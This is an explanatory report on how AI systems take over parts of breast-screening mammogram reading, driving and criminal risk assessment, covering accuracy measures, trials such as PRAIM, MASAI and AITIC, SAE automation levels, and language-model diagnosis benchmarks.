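# How AI systems are replacing human analysis in medical diagnosis, driving and criminal sentencing

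## What is handed over, and how accuracy is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of radiologists, drivers and court officials. Some look for cancer on X-ray images, some steer cars through city traffic, and some estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Sometimes a person considers the system's output but still makes every decision, and sometimes nobody looks at the individual case. Anyone judging such a handover needs to know which arrangement is in place and how often the system is right compared with the person who did the job before.

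### Three decisions as people made them

In breast screening, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images) examines mammograms, which are X-rays of the breasts, and decides whether a woman should come back for tests or can wait until the next screening round. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, according to MedTech Dive. Vara, a Berlin company, says around 97% of the images are normal, so most of the work goes into confirming that nothing is wrong. Vara has an interest in making that point because it sells AI for breast screening.

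Drivers make a continuous series of small decisions that no second person checks. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for automated driving, divides the task into steering, controlling speed, watching the road and recognising what is on it, responding to what appears, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures. The definition excludes choosing where to go and when to travel.

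A judge passing sentence often has a report from a probation officer. It covers the defendant's record and circumstances, and usually the risk of a further offence. That risk is only one factor, because a sentence is also meant to punish. The judge weighs the report against the seriousness of the crime, the limits set by law and the lawyers' arguments.

Parole, a decision related to sentencing, shows how much can depend on an adviser. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of Pennsylvania prisoners interviewed for early release in 1977 and 1978. An interviewer made a recommendation, and the parole board made the final decision. The board departed from the recommendation in one of 743 final decisions. Those advisers were human, but the figure is a reason not to assume that whoever formally makes a decision is the one who determines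 it.

### Four degrees of handover

In decision support, the lowest degree of handover, the machine advises and a person makes every decision. Early mammography software marked a region for the radiologist to look at, and later products also grade how suspicious it appears. The radiologist reads the image in both cases.

Triage goes further, because the machine's sorting determines which cases get more human attention, less, or none. At an urban safety-net facility, Maggie Chung of the University of California, San Francisco, and her colleagues tried this with Mirai, a program that estimates a woman's cancer risk from her mammogram. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) reports that Mirai flagged 525 of 4,145 mammograms as high-risk, and that 100 women accepted an offer of faster care. Doctors found cancer at a rate of 60 per 1,000 in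 that group, against 2.3 per 1,000 among women whom Mirai had not flagged. The higher rate represents only about six women, so its exact value deserves little weight. Doctors still interpreted the images, but Mirai's estimates changed which women had to wait.

At the next degree, the machine decides unless someone overrules it, as when a car steers and brakes while its driver watches. At the final degree, the machine's output takes effect without a person reviewing the individual case. Such a system is autonomous, even if staff monitor its overall performance.

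| Field | Current system | Degree of handover | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Vara's Autonomous Triage, certified for screening mammograms in Europe | Decides alone on exams it classes as clearly normal | At least one radiologist reads every other exam |
| Driving | Waymo's driverless taxis | Decides alone within set operating limits | Passengers choose the destination; staff run the fleet |
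| Criminal sentencing | COMPAS, a risk score in use in some US courts | Advises | A judge sets the sentence |

AI replaces human analysis to different degrees in the three fields. It reports some medical scans alone. The company Vara says that IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, became the first autonomous system in diagnostic imaging many years ago. Vara's own certificate for mammograms is new, and the company does not expect screening programmes to adopt the product at once. AI also drives some cars alone. In sentencing, it mostly replaces part of the analysis behind a decision that a judge still signs.

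### The SAE levels of driving automation

Of the three fields, only driving has its own widely used scale of automation. SAE International defines six levels according to which parts of the driving task the system performs and which it leaves to a person.

At Level 0 the driver does everything, even if the car can brake by itself in an emergency. A Level 1 system controls either the steering or the speed for a sustained period. A Level 2 system controls both, while the driver keeps watching the road and steps in when necessary. SAE says features at these two levels "support—but do not replace—a driver".

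From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving while it is switched on, including watching the road. At Level 3, a person must stay ready to take over when the system signals, and has at least several seconds to respond. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over, so everyone on board is a passenger. It is designed for particular roads, areas, speeds and weather, which SAE calls its "operational design domain". If something breaks or the car is about to leave that domain, the system brings the car to a safe stop by itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder. A Level 5 system would work the same way without those limits, so the car could go wherever and whenever a typically skilled human driver reasonably could.

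*Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a reference note from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, puts systems from Tesla, BMW and Ford at Level 2 and Waymo at Level 4, and lists nothing at Level 5 as of early 2026. Level 2 systems, which require human supervision, have reached 70.5% of passenger vehicles in China, according to a government figure reported in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

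According to SAE International, a car's automation level indicates who should be driving, not how well the system drives. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and in SAE's view no set of tests could establish the level conclusively. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but they need far less capable technology than a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather. The level also stays the same when people misuse the system. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still, by definition, the person who is supposed to take over.

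SAE also declines to call these systems "autonomous", partly because some depend on outside communication and all obey their users' commands. The public probably doesn't follow such distinctions. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale, and found a gap between the clarity it offers and what those groups understand. They add that it is hard to propose a clearly better scheme.

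### Measures of accuracy

A claim that a system is "90% accurate" can mean several things, some of them nearly worthless. If 1,000 people take a screening test for a disease that 10 of them have, the base rate, or the share of the group with the disease, is 1%.

Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a condition that 10 of them have. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, so a test with 90% sensitivity flags 9 of the 10 and misses one. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears. If specificity is also 90%, the test clears 891 of the 990 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 99. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people wrongly flagged, here 10%, and always equals one minus the specificity.

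The test has now flagged 108 people, of whom 9 are ill, so its positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who are ill) is 8.3%. A patient who is told that a "90% accurate" test has flagged her will probably not guess that the odds are eleven to one that she is not ill.

A weaker tool might be a risk score with 65% sensitivity and specificity, used on 1,000 defendants, 40% of whom will be arrested again.

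| | Disease screening | Rearrest |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% (10 of 1,000) | 40% (400 of 1,000) |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 90% each | 65% each |
| True cases flagged | 9 | 260 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 99 | 210 |
| All flagged | 108 | 470 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 55% |
| True cases missed | 1 | 140 |

The worse tool produces the more trustworthy flags, purely because true cases are common in the group. In general:

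positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

Each tool also clears some people wrongly. In the screening example, one of the 892 people cleared is ill. In the rearrest example, 140 of the 530 people cleared, about 26%, are later arrested. When a disease is rare, it is much easier to let a machine issue all-clears alone, but it is also easy for the machine to achieve high overall accuracy. A program that cleared everybody in the screening example without looking would be correct for 990 of the 1,000 people, compared with 900 for the actual test, even though it would never find a case.

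Sensitivity means little without specificity, because most systems produce a score and someone has to choose the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Researchers often fix one measure and report the other. The Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Could Provide 'Early Alert' for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026) describes a Swedish test of three commercial programs on old mammograms. At 90% specificity, the programs flagged up to 39.3% of women with breast cancer two years before their diagnosis, and up to 19.7% six years before.

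The Swedish sample also shows how the base rate affects predictive value. Of its 31,394 patients, 38.5% had a cancer diagnosis, far more than any screening programme would find. In a group with that much cancer, about 71% of the patients flagged by a program with 39.3% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have the disease. In a group where one woman in 100 has cancer, fewer than 4% of those flagged would have it. These two percentages are calculated from the formula, not reported by the study. They are a good reason to check how common a condition was among the people tested when a study reports a high predictive value.

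Calibration applies to scores rather than yes-or-no flags. A score is calibrated if people who receive the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. For example, if 60% of the men with a score of 7 are arrested again, so are 60% of the women with a 7. Calibration doesn't guarantee that a score distinguishes high-risk people from low-risk people. If the groups had equal base rates, a score that gave everyone the same number would be calibrated, but a judge couldn't use it to see who is riskier than whom.

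All these measures depend on someone eventually learning the truth, and the three fields differ sharply in how far that is possible. In cancer screening, a biopsy can confirm or refute a suspicious finding, and some missed cancers surface later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a scan that looked normal. For driving, researchers compare crashes per mile with a human benchmark, because there are no flagged and unflagged people to count. Courts have the poorest evidence. A new arrest or conviction stands in for a new crime, though Dawes and colleagues point out that recorded offences are a small minority of those people commit. A defendant imprisoned because of a high score also has little chance to show that the score was wrong.

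### Formulas against experts

The idea that a calculation might beat a professional is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing expert judgement, which he called clinical, with fixed statistical rules for making predictions from the same facts. The rules did as well or better in most of the few studies then available, and later research found the same. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a review of 136 studies in which no more than 5% favoured the expert.

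Meehl insisted that the expert and the rule have the same information, and that researchers check the rule on cases other than those they built it from, or otherwise make sure that it had not merely fitted the quirks of one sample. Dawes and colleagues collected results from ten areas, including bankruptcy, where bank loan officers predicted 74% of outcomes correctly and a formula 82%. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and also gave each an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings had some, which showed that the pathologists had seen useful information but combined it badly.

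The Pennsylvania parole study found much the same. About a quarter of the released prisoners failed on parole within a year, and the interviewers' ratings barely predicted which ones. The ratings' highest correlation with any outcome was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A rule using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is better but still poor, since it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. Much of the rest may depend on things nobody can know in advance, such as which old friends a parolee runs into in the first days after release.

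Experts who saw a formula's answer and could adjust it did worse than the formula alone in the few settings where researchers had tried this compromise by 1993.

There were exceptions, particularly in medicine. Doctors who had examined intensive-care patients in person predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for severity of illness. Dawes and colleagues reply that the doctors had more information than the score did, and that a later version, APACHE-III, beat such judgement at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. The reply is fair, but it implies that somebody has to notice the facts before a formula can combine them. In most of this research, people did that part, such as a pathologist grading the slide or a clerk counting the convictions. The evidence is therefore a good guide to a court's risk score, which also combines coded facts, but a much weaker one to software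 that interprets scans or road scenes itself. It also leaves out the purpose of sentencing, since a better forecast of rearrest does not settle how much punishment an offence deserves.

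## Reading scans with fewer radiologists, or with none

Software that interprets images by itself needs its own evidence, and most of the good evidence comes from breast screening. Screening programmes put every woman through the same steps and later learn about many of the cancers they missed. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe the steps in Germany. Two radiologists independently read four X-ray images, two of each breast. If either finds something suspicious, they meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests such as ultrasound. If both clear her, she gets a normal result. AI can prompt the two initial readers or replace one or both of them.

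### A prompt for the radiologist

In the most cautious workflow, the software only marks the image to help radiologists decide. Two people still read every scan, and a radiologist signs the report. The gain in accuracy is modest. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a test in which one program's prompts raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. A reading took about two and a half minutes with or without the prompts.

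Tests of this kind can overstate how well software performs. The same recommendations summarise a review in which AI beat radiologists in reader studies, where doctors read a set of cases for research, but did only as well as radiologists' original readings in consecutive screening cases. Performance in a working clinic therefore has to be measured separately, which was the aim of PRAIM, the German study that Eisemann and colleagues report.

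In PRAIM, Vara's software gave radiologists two kinds of prompt. It tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before anyone opened them. It also had what the researchers call a safety net, an alert that appeared only if the radiologist had read a scan without help and cleared it, but the software scored it as highly suspicious. She could then change her mind or dismiss the alert. Showing the alert only after this first reading is meant to limit automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine.

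PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of two radiologists used the AI-supported viewer. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in that group and 5.7 in the other. The rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 5.7% to 30.8%. The safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer.

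The study's weak point is that it did not randomly assign women to the two groups. Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each scan, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it could enlarge all four images at once. As a result, scans that showed cancer disproportionately ended up in the group without AI. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan. Instead, they gave most weight to scans that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, based on which pair of radiologists read them and how the software had tagged them.

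This correction changes the results a lot. In the raw counts, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0, a much smaller gap than after adjustment. The AI group also had more recalls, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, but after adjustment its recall rate was slightly lower, at 37.4 against 38.3. The adjustment may well be right, since the researchers knew which way the bias ran, and a check that should have shown no effect showed almost none. But the claim that PRAIM found more cancers without more recalls depends on the statistical model for the recall result, and a model can't correct for reasons nobody recorded. MedTech Dive notes that Vara paid for the study, and the study's second author, Stefan Bunk, co-founded the company.

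### The software as one of the two readers

The next step is for the software to replace one of the two radiologists. One radiologist reads the scan and the software scores it separately. Any scan that either one flags goes to other doctors for a decision. If neither flags it, the woman gets a normal result after only one person has read her scan. That radiologist is still responsible for the report.

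ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists on the same women. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers (confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. The study also tried the software as a third reader on top of the usual two, which adds a check but does not reduce the radiologists' reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists could not see the software's results, and that a scan above a preset score went to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had cleared it.

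In both versions doctors can overrule the system's alerts, and it is hard to know how often they are right to do so. PRAIM's radiologists dismissed just over half of the alerts they saw. They spared some healthy women a recall but may also have missed some cancers. Eisemann and colleagues expect to find out only after two or three years of follow-up.

Regulators and health services are already approving and testing this workflow. Vara's software has European approval as an independent second reader (Vara, 2026). In the UK, nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years in a trial of whether most images need one specialist instead of two, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. A specialist will still look at every scan. Recruitment has begun in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites.

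### One reader or two

MASAI, a Swedish trial, used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Transpara, a commercial program from ScreenPoint Medical, scored each one from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. A radiologist still read and reported every scan, but most women no longer had a second reader.

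The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this workflow or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19. Random assignment prevented doctors from steering the easy scans into one group, a problem PRAIM had to correct for.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 6.1 cancers per 1,000 were found with AI and 5.1 without it among the first 80,033 women, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among all the women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 without AI, or 29% more, and did 44% less screen reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

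The researchers made interval cancers their main measure because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that a workflow is better, since some of those cancers might never have caused trouble. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
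|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces the rate. Many reports still present this as an established benefit. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* does so in its headline, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes the 12% as a reduction that AI-assisted screening achieved.

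MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new workflow was not worse than the old one by more than a preset margin of 20%. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial met its goal because 18% is within the margin, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the range also includes no difference. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. If the two workflows were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

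Anyone deciding whether to adopt the workflow might care more about the bad end of the range, an 18% increase, than about the 12%. That increase would mean about three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women screened. Whether to accept that possibility in return for nearly halving the reading workload depends on priorities, as did the choice of the 20% margin.

There are hints that the AI workflow was better, rather than just no worse. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These categories overlap, however, and Gommers and colleagues offer the comparison only as a description. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* wrongly lists these counts of women as rates per 1,000, and its headline has the main finding backwards.

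The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but finding extra cancers that would never have caused symptoms would also raise it. The researchers could only count detected cancers, so sensitivity here is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000, or 80.5%. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, but only 0.2 fewer appeared in the interval afterwards. Most of the other 1.2 would presumably have come to light at a later screening, or never. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next screening round, which should help to distinguish between these two possibilities.

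MASAI also tested only one version of one program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version, 1.7, with the later 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so about one in eight scored lower and would have had a single reader under MASAI's rule. The newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of them. Both versions gave a 10 to about 45% of interval cancers. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader even if the rule stays the same.

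### Where "clearly normal" begins

Under MASAI's rule, a radiologist can still catch a cancer on a scan that the software scored as low-risk. That chance disappears if scans below the low-risk threshold are reported as normal without a radiologist reading them. One or two radiologists still read every scan above the threshold.

The choice of threshold is partly a decision about workload. Vara's program scores each examination from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most suspicious. For PRAIM, the developers used older data representative of German screening to set the "normal" threshold so that about 60% of scans would fall below it. They could have chosen 50% or 70%. Any threshold will label some scans with cancer as normal, and a higher threshold will mislabel more of them.

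Suppose, to illustrate the trade-off, that 100,000 women attend screening and 600 of them have cancer. If the software clears 60,000 women, including 2% of those with cancer, 12 women with cancer get a normal result without anyone looking at their scans. The other two rows of the table, also invented, show what might happen if the programme moved the cut-off.

| Women cleared unseen | Share of all cancers among them | Women with cancer cleared | Scans left for radiologists |
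|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1% | 6 | 50,000 |
| 60,000 | 2% | 12 | 40,000 |
| 70,000 | 4% | 24 | 30,000 |

Having the software clear 60,000 scans instead of 50,000 misses six more cancers. Clearing another 10,000 saves the same amount of reading but misses 12 more, because the scans closest to the cut-off are the most suspicious of those the software would clear. The average risk for a cleared woman (one in 5,000 in the middle row) doesn't show this increase because it combines the borderline scans with the many that are plainly normal.

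Two radiologists would also have missed some of the 12 women's cancers. About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some of these grow so fast that they weren't there on the day of the scan, some don't show up on a mammogram, and some were visible but the radiologist missed them. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) sorted the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers into those with no visible signs of cancer, those with minimal signs, and those with clear signs that were missed. If radiologists would have missed five of the 12 cancers in the example, leaving the scans unread delays seven diagnoses.

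The size of that human share in practice is uncertain. In PRAIM, the software tagged 262,055 scans as normal, but radiologists read them anyway and found 45 cancers. That is about ten for every 60,000 scans and 1.6% of all the cancers found in the study, close to the 2% in the example. The count leaves out any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, so the 2% may understate the share of all cancers that the software misses.

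Radiologists recalled 3,067 of the women whose scans had a normal tag to find the 45 cancers, or 68 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven across the whole study. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans, recalls would still have been 15% lower than in the group without AI, and radiologists would have found 16.7% more cancers. The extra cancers found in the remaining scans, including those from the safety net, outnumbered those that would have been missed. But the researchers made this estimate after the fact, and it has all of PRAIM's problems with the choice of viewer.

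### A trial of leaving scans unread

The Spanish trial AITIC has tested the idea more directly. Allegretto describes the results, which came out in March 2026, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The researchers applied two strategies to the scans of 31,301 women in Córdoba. In the first, two radiologists read every scan. In the second, scans that Transpara classed as low-risk counted as normal without being read, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Because every scan also had an ordinary double reading, the researchers could identify some of the cancers that would have been missed in the unread scans.

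The AI strategy cut the radiologists' reading by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% of women to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each extra cancer detected. In PRAIM's calculation, by contrast, leaving scans unread reduced recalls. The difference may come from how the software helped with the remaining scans, since PRAIM's radiologists mostly saw what the software had flagged only after forming their own view.

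ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) adds that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers, compared with 54 missed without AI. Only one of the two radiologists had spotted 10 of those 11, which suggests that they were hard to see. ScreenPoint sells the software, and its two counts probably use different definitions of a missed cancer, because the gap of 43 is larger than the 30 or so that the detection rates imply.

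The Spanish researchers want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software in place before autonomous use begins, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. A radiologist who reads every scan will also notice blurred or badly positioned ones, so an autonomous workflow needs another way to catch them. ScreenPoint states that Transpara's current certificates do not cover autonomous use.

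### Systems certified to work alone

IDx-DR, the first eye-disease program, is now sold as LumineticsCore. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018 to look for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. A clinic photographs the patient's retina, and the program reports whether she needs to see an eye specialist. It issues both positive and negative results, but a specialist then examines everyone it refers.

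Oxipit's ChestLink, which received European clearance in 2022, reports only the chest X-rays it classes as normal and leaves the others to radiologists. The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* notes that such programs are contentious and that radiologists had spent several years resisting efforts to automate parts of their job completely. A normal chest X-ray is arguably harder to certify than a healthy retina in a diabetic patient, because a chest X-ray can show many different diseases and the program has to exclude all of them.

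Vara's September 2026 certificate for Autonomous Triage brought the same approach to breast screening. The certificate covers only organised screening (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*). It rightly excludes women who go to their doctor with a lump, because cancer is far more common among women with symptoms, so a wrong all-clear is more likely.

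Constantin also notes that Vara's main study tested a different mode, which is the most serious reservation about the certificate. Vara says that PRAIM provided "an important evidence base" for it, but in PRAIM at least two radiologists read every scan, including those tagged as normal. The study shows how many cancers those radiologists caught when they read scans after the software, and the autonomous mode removes those radiologists. Vara relies on a monitoring system, ATMON, to return a site to full human reading if performance slips.

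No screening programme appears to have switched on the autonomous mode yet, as Vara expected. The company offers it across Europe, but any rollout depends on national guidelines. Vara's software already runs in more than half of Germany's breast screening programme (more than 60%, according to Vara's post about the certificate), but that share doesn't measure how many women would be offered, or would accept, a result that no doctor had seen.

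### Overdiagnosis and untested groups

The most difficult objection to all these workflows is overdiagnosis, finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She may have unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy, and neither she nor her doctor will ever know. The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may become invasive. In PRAIM, AI support raised detection of DCIS from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for more than half of the extra cancers. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

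Eisemann and colleagues reply that some of the extra DCIS may be cancer caught early, before it could become invasive. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel makes a stronger case for MASAI: most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This pattern is better than PRAIM's, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a small tumour that has not spread may have been caught in time or may never have been going to spread. The next screening round is a better test, because if AI merely finds cancers sooner, fewer should remain to be found in the AI group.

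A second objection is that the evidence comes from a narrow range of settings. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that MASAI took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. MASAI also recorded no data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the software worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups. PRAIM partly addresses this objection because it involved 119 radiologists, another company's software and machines from five manufacturers, and did not exclude sites or groups of women. AITIC adds a third country, but it used the same version of Transpara as MASAI.

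All of these programmes are European, however, and normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Where only one does, as is usual in the United States, AI can reduce the number of readings only if some scans are not read by a radiologist at all. MASAI's results can't justify leaving scans unread, and AITIC's can justify it only for programmes in which two radiologists read the remaining scans.

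### What happens to the radiologists

Reducing screen reading does not reduce the need for radiologists by the same proportion. MASAI's 44% saving covers only screen reading, and radiologists also attend consensus conferences, examine recalled women and perform biopsies. Scans tagged normal are also quicker to read, taking an average of 39 seconds in PRAIM, compared with 67 seconds for other scans. By a rough calculation from those averages, leaving the normal-tagged scans unread would remove 57% of the readings but only about 45% of the reading time.

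Eisemann and colleagues note that screening programmes already lack radiologists, and that new guidelines add to the work by extending screening to women in their forties and early seventies. They do not propose employing fewer radiologists, and neither does Jessie Gommers, the first author of MASAI's final results, or NHS England. Gommers said in a news release from *The Lancet*, quoted by AJMC (2026), that MASAI's findings could justify using AI to relieve radiologists so that they can do other clinical work. NHS England likewise hopes that its trial will free hundreds of radiologists and other specialists to see patients.

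In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists, the profession's UK body, welcomes the NHS trial but warns that the tool will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The College has an interest in saying so because it represents radiologists, but the timetable supports its warning, since a trial that recruits for three years can't shorten this year's waiting lists.

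AI can also create work for radiologists. UA.News' *Sweden* summarises a Swedish trial in which a program examined the mammograms of 59,810 women whom screening had cleared, and classed 4,555 of them as at high risk of a cancer that the mammogram had missed. The researchers offered some of these women an MRI scan. Late detection, which included interval cancers and tumours that had grown large or spread, fell from 26 to five cases per 1,000 women in the group offered the scan. The program is still a research tool and is not authorised for clinical use. If a screening programme adopted it, about one in 13 women with a normal mammogram would be eligible for a further scan, and radiologists would have to read the extra scans.

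## Diagnosis by language models from symptoms and records

Unlike someone reading a mammogram, a clinician diagnosing a cough may start with only one sentence from the patient, and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can now do all of this in writing, and in many tests they name the right disease more often than doctors do. It is much less clear whether patients recover better as a result. In a randomised trial in Kenya, reported in June 2026, clinicians with a language model wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans than those without one, but treatment failed about as often in both groups.

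Diagnosis is harder for language models when they have to ask questions. According to *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), models often became less accurate when researchers replaced written case summaries with simulated conversations.

### From a complaint to a ranked list

AMIE, a research system from Google, interviews patients by text. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) divides AMIE's conversations into five phases.

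A 58-year-old woman types that she has had a dry cough for six weeks. AMIE's intake questions cover her age and main complaint. It then takes a history, choosing each question based on the diagnoses still possible and the facts still missing. A cough like this might follow a cold, or come from asthma, acid reflux, a medicine or, less probably, lung cancer. The woman hasn't had a cold and has never smoked, but she takes a tablet for blood pressure. Asked which one, she answers that she started lisinopril three months ago. Lisinopril belongs to a class of drugs that often cause a dry cough, so a side effect becomes the most likely diagnosis.

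In the third phase, AMIE asks about wheezing, weight loss and blood to help distinguish between the remaining candidates. It summarises the patient's account so that she can correct it, and she adds that she has heartburn at night, which moves reflux up to second place. AMIE then presents the list (side effect, reflux, asthma) as possibilities to discuss with her doctor, who could change the tablet or order a chest X-ray. In the last phase she can ask questions, and AMIE may still revise its assessment.

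The result depends heavily on the question about medicines. Without it, the list could have left out the most likely cause and still looked just as sensible. Asking every question and ordering every test isn't practical, because patients tire of questions, and tests cost money and take time. A researcher interviewed by Medical Economics similarly says that a model that reaches the right final diagnosis may have ordered too many tests, or delayed a stroke patient's care by considering diagnoses that should not have been on the list.

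### Published case puzzles

Microsoft's MAI-DxO also orders tests, but only in simulation. The software has an existing language model play a panel of doctors, who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and choose what to check next. In Microsoft's test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the system receives a short summary of a case and has to request each further finding from a second program, the gatekeeper. Microsoft scores the system on the accuracy of its diagnosis and the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

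*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a preprint, tested MAI-DxO on 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO solved 85.5% of them at $7,184 a case using OpenAI's o3 model, or 79.9% at $2,397 in a cheaper setting. The o3 model alone solved 78.6% at $7,850. In October 2026, *Science* published an updated version of the study with newer models and 325 additional cases from emergency departments. The table combines scores from *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) and Inc. Russia.

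| | Journal puzzles | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors | 36.1% (22% without reference materials) | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | About the same as with MAI-DxO |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 72% | About 85% |
| GPT-5.5 with MAI-DxO | Almost 87% | About 85% |

Microsoft's claim that MAI-DxO is up to four times as accurate as doctors is based on a comparison with doctors who had no reference materials. Against those who could look things up, the ratio falls to 2.3. All the doctors worked without colleagues, and Inc. Russia points out that specialists or teams, who usually handle such difficult cases, took no part. A general practitioner who cannot make a diagnosis would normally refer the patient, but the doctors were scored on naming the disease and got no credit for referrals.

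Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. MAI-DxO raised GPT-5's score on the puzzles by about four percentage points and cut the cost by around $3,000 a case, but it made almost no difference on the emergency cases.

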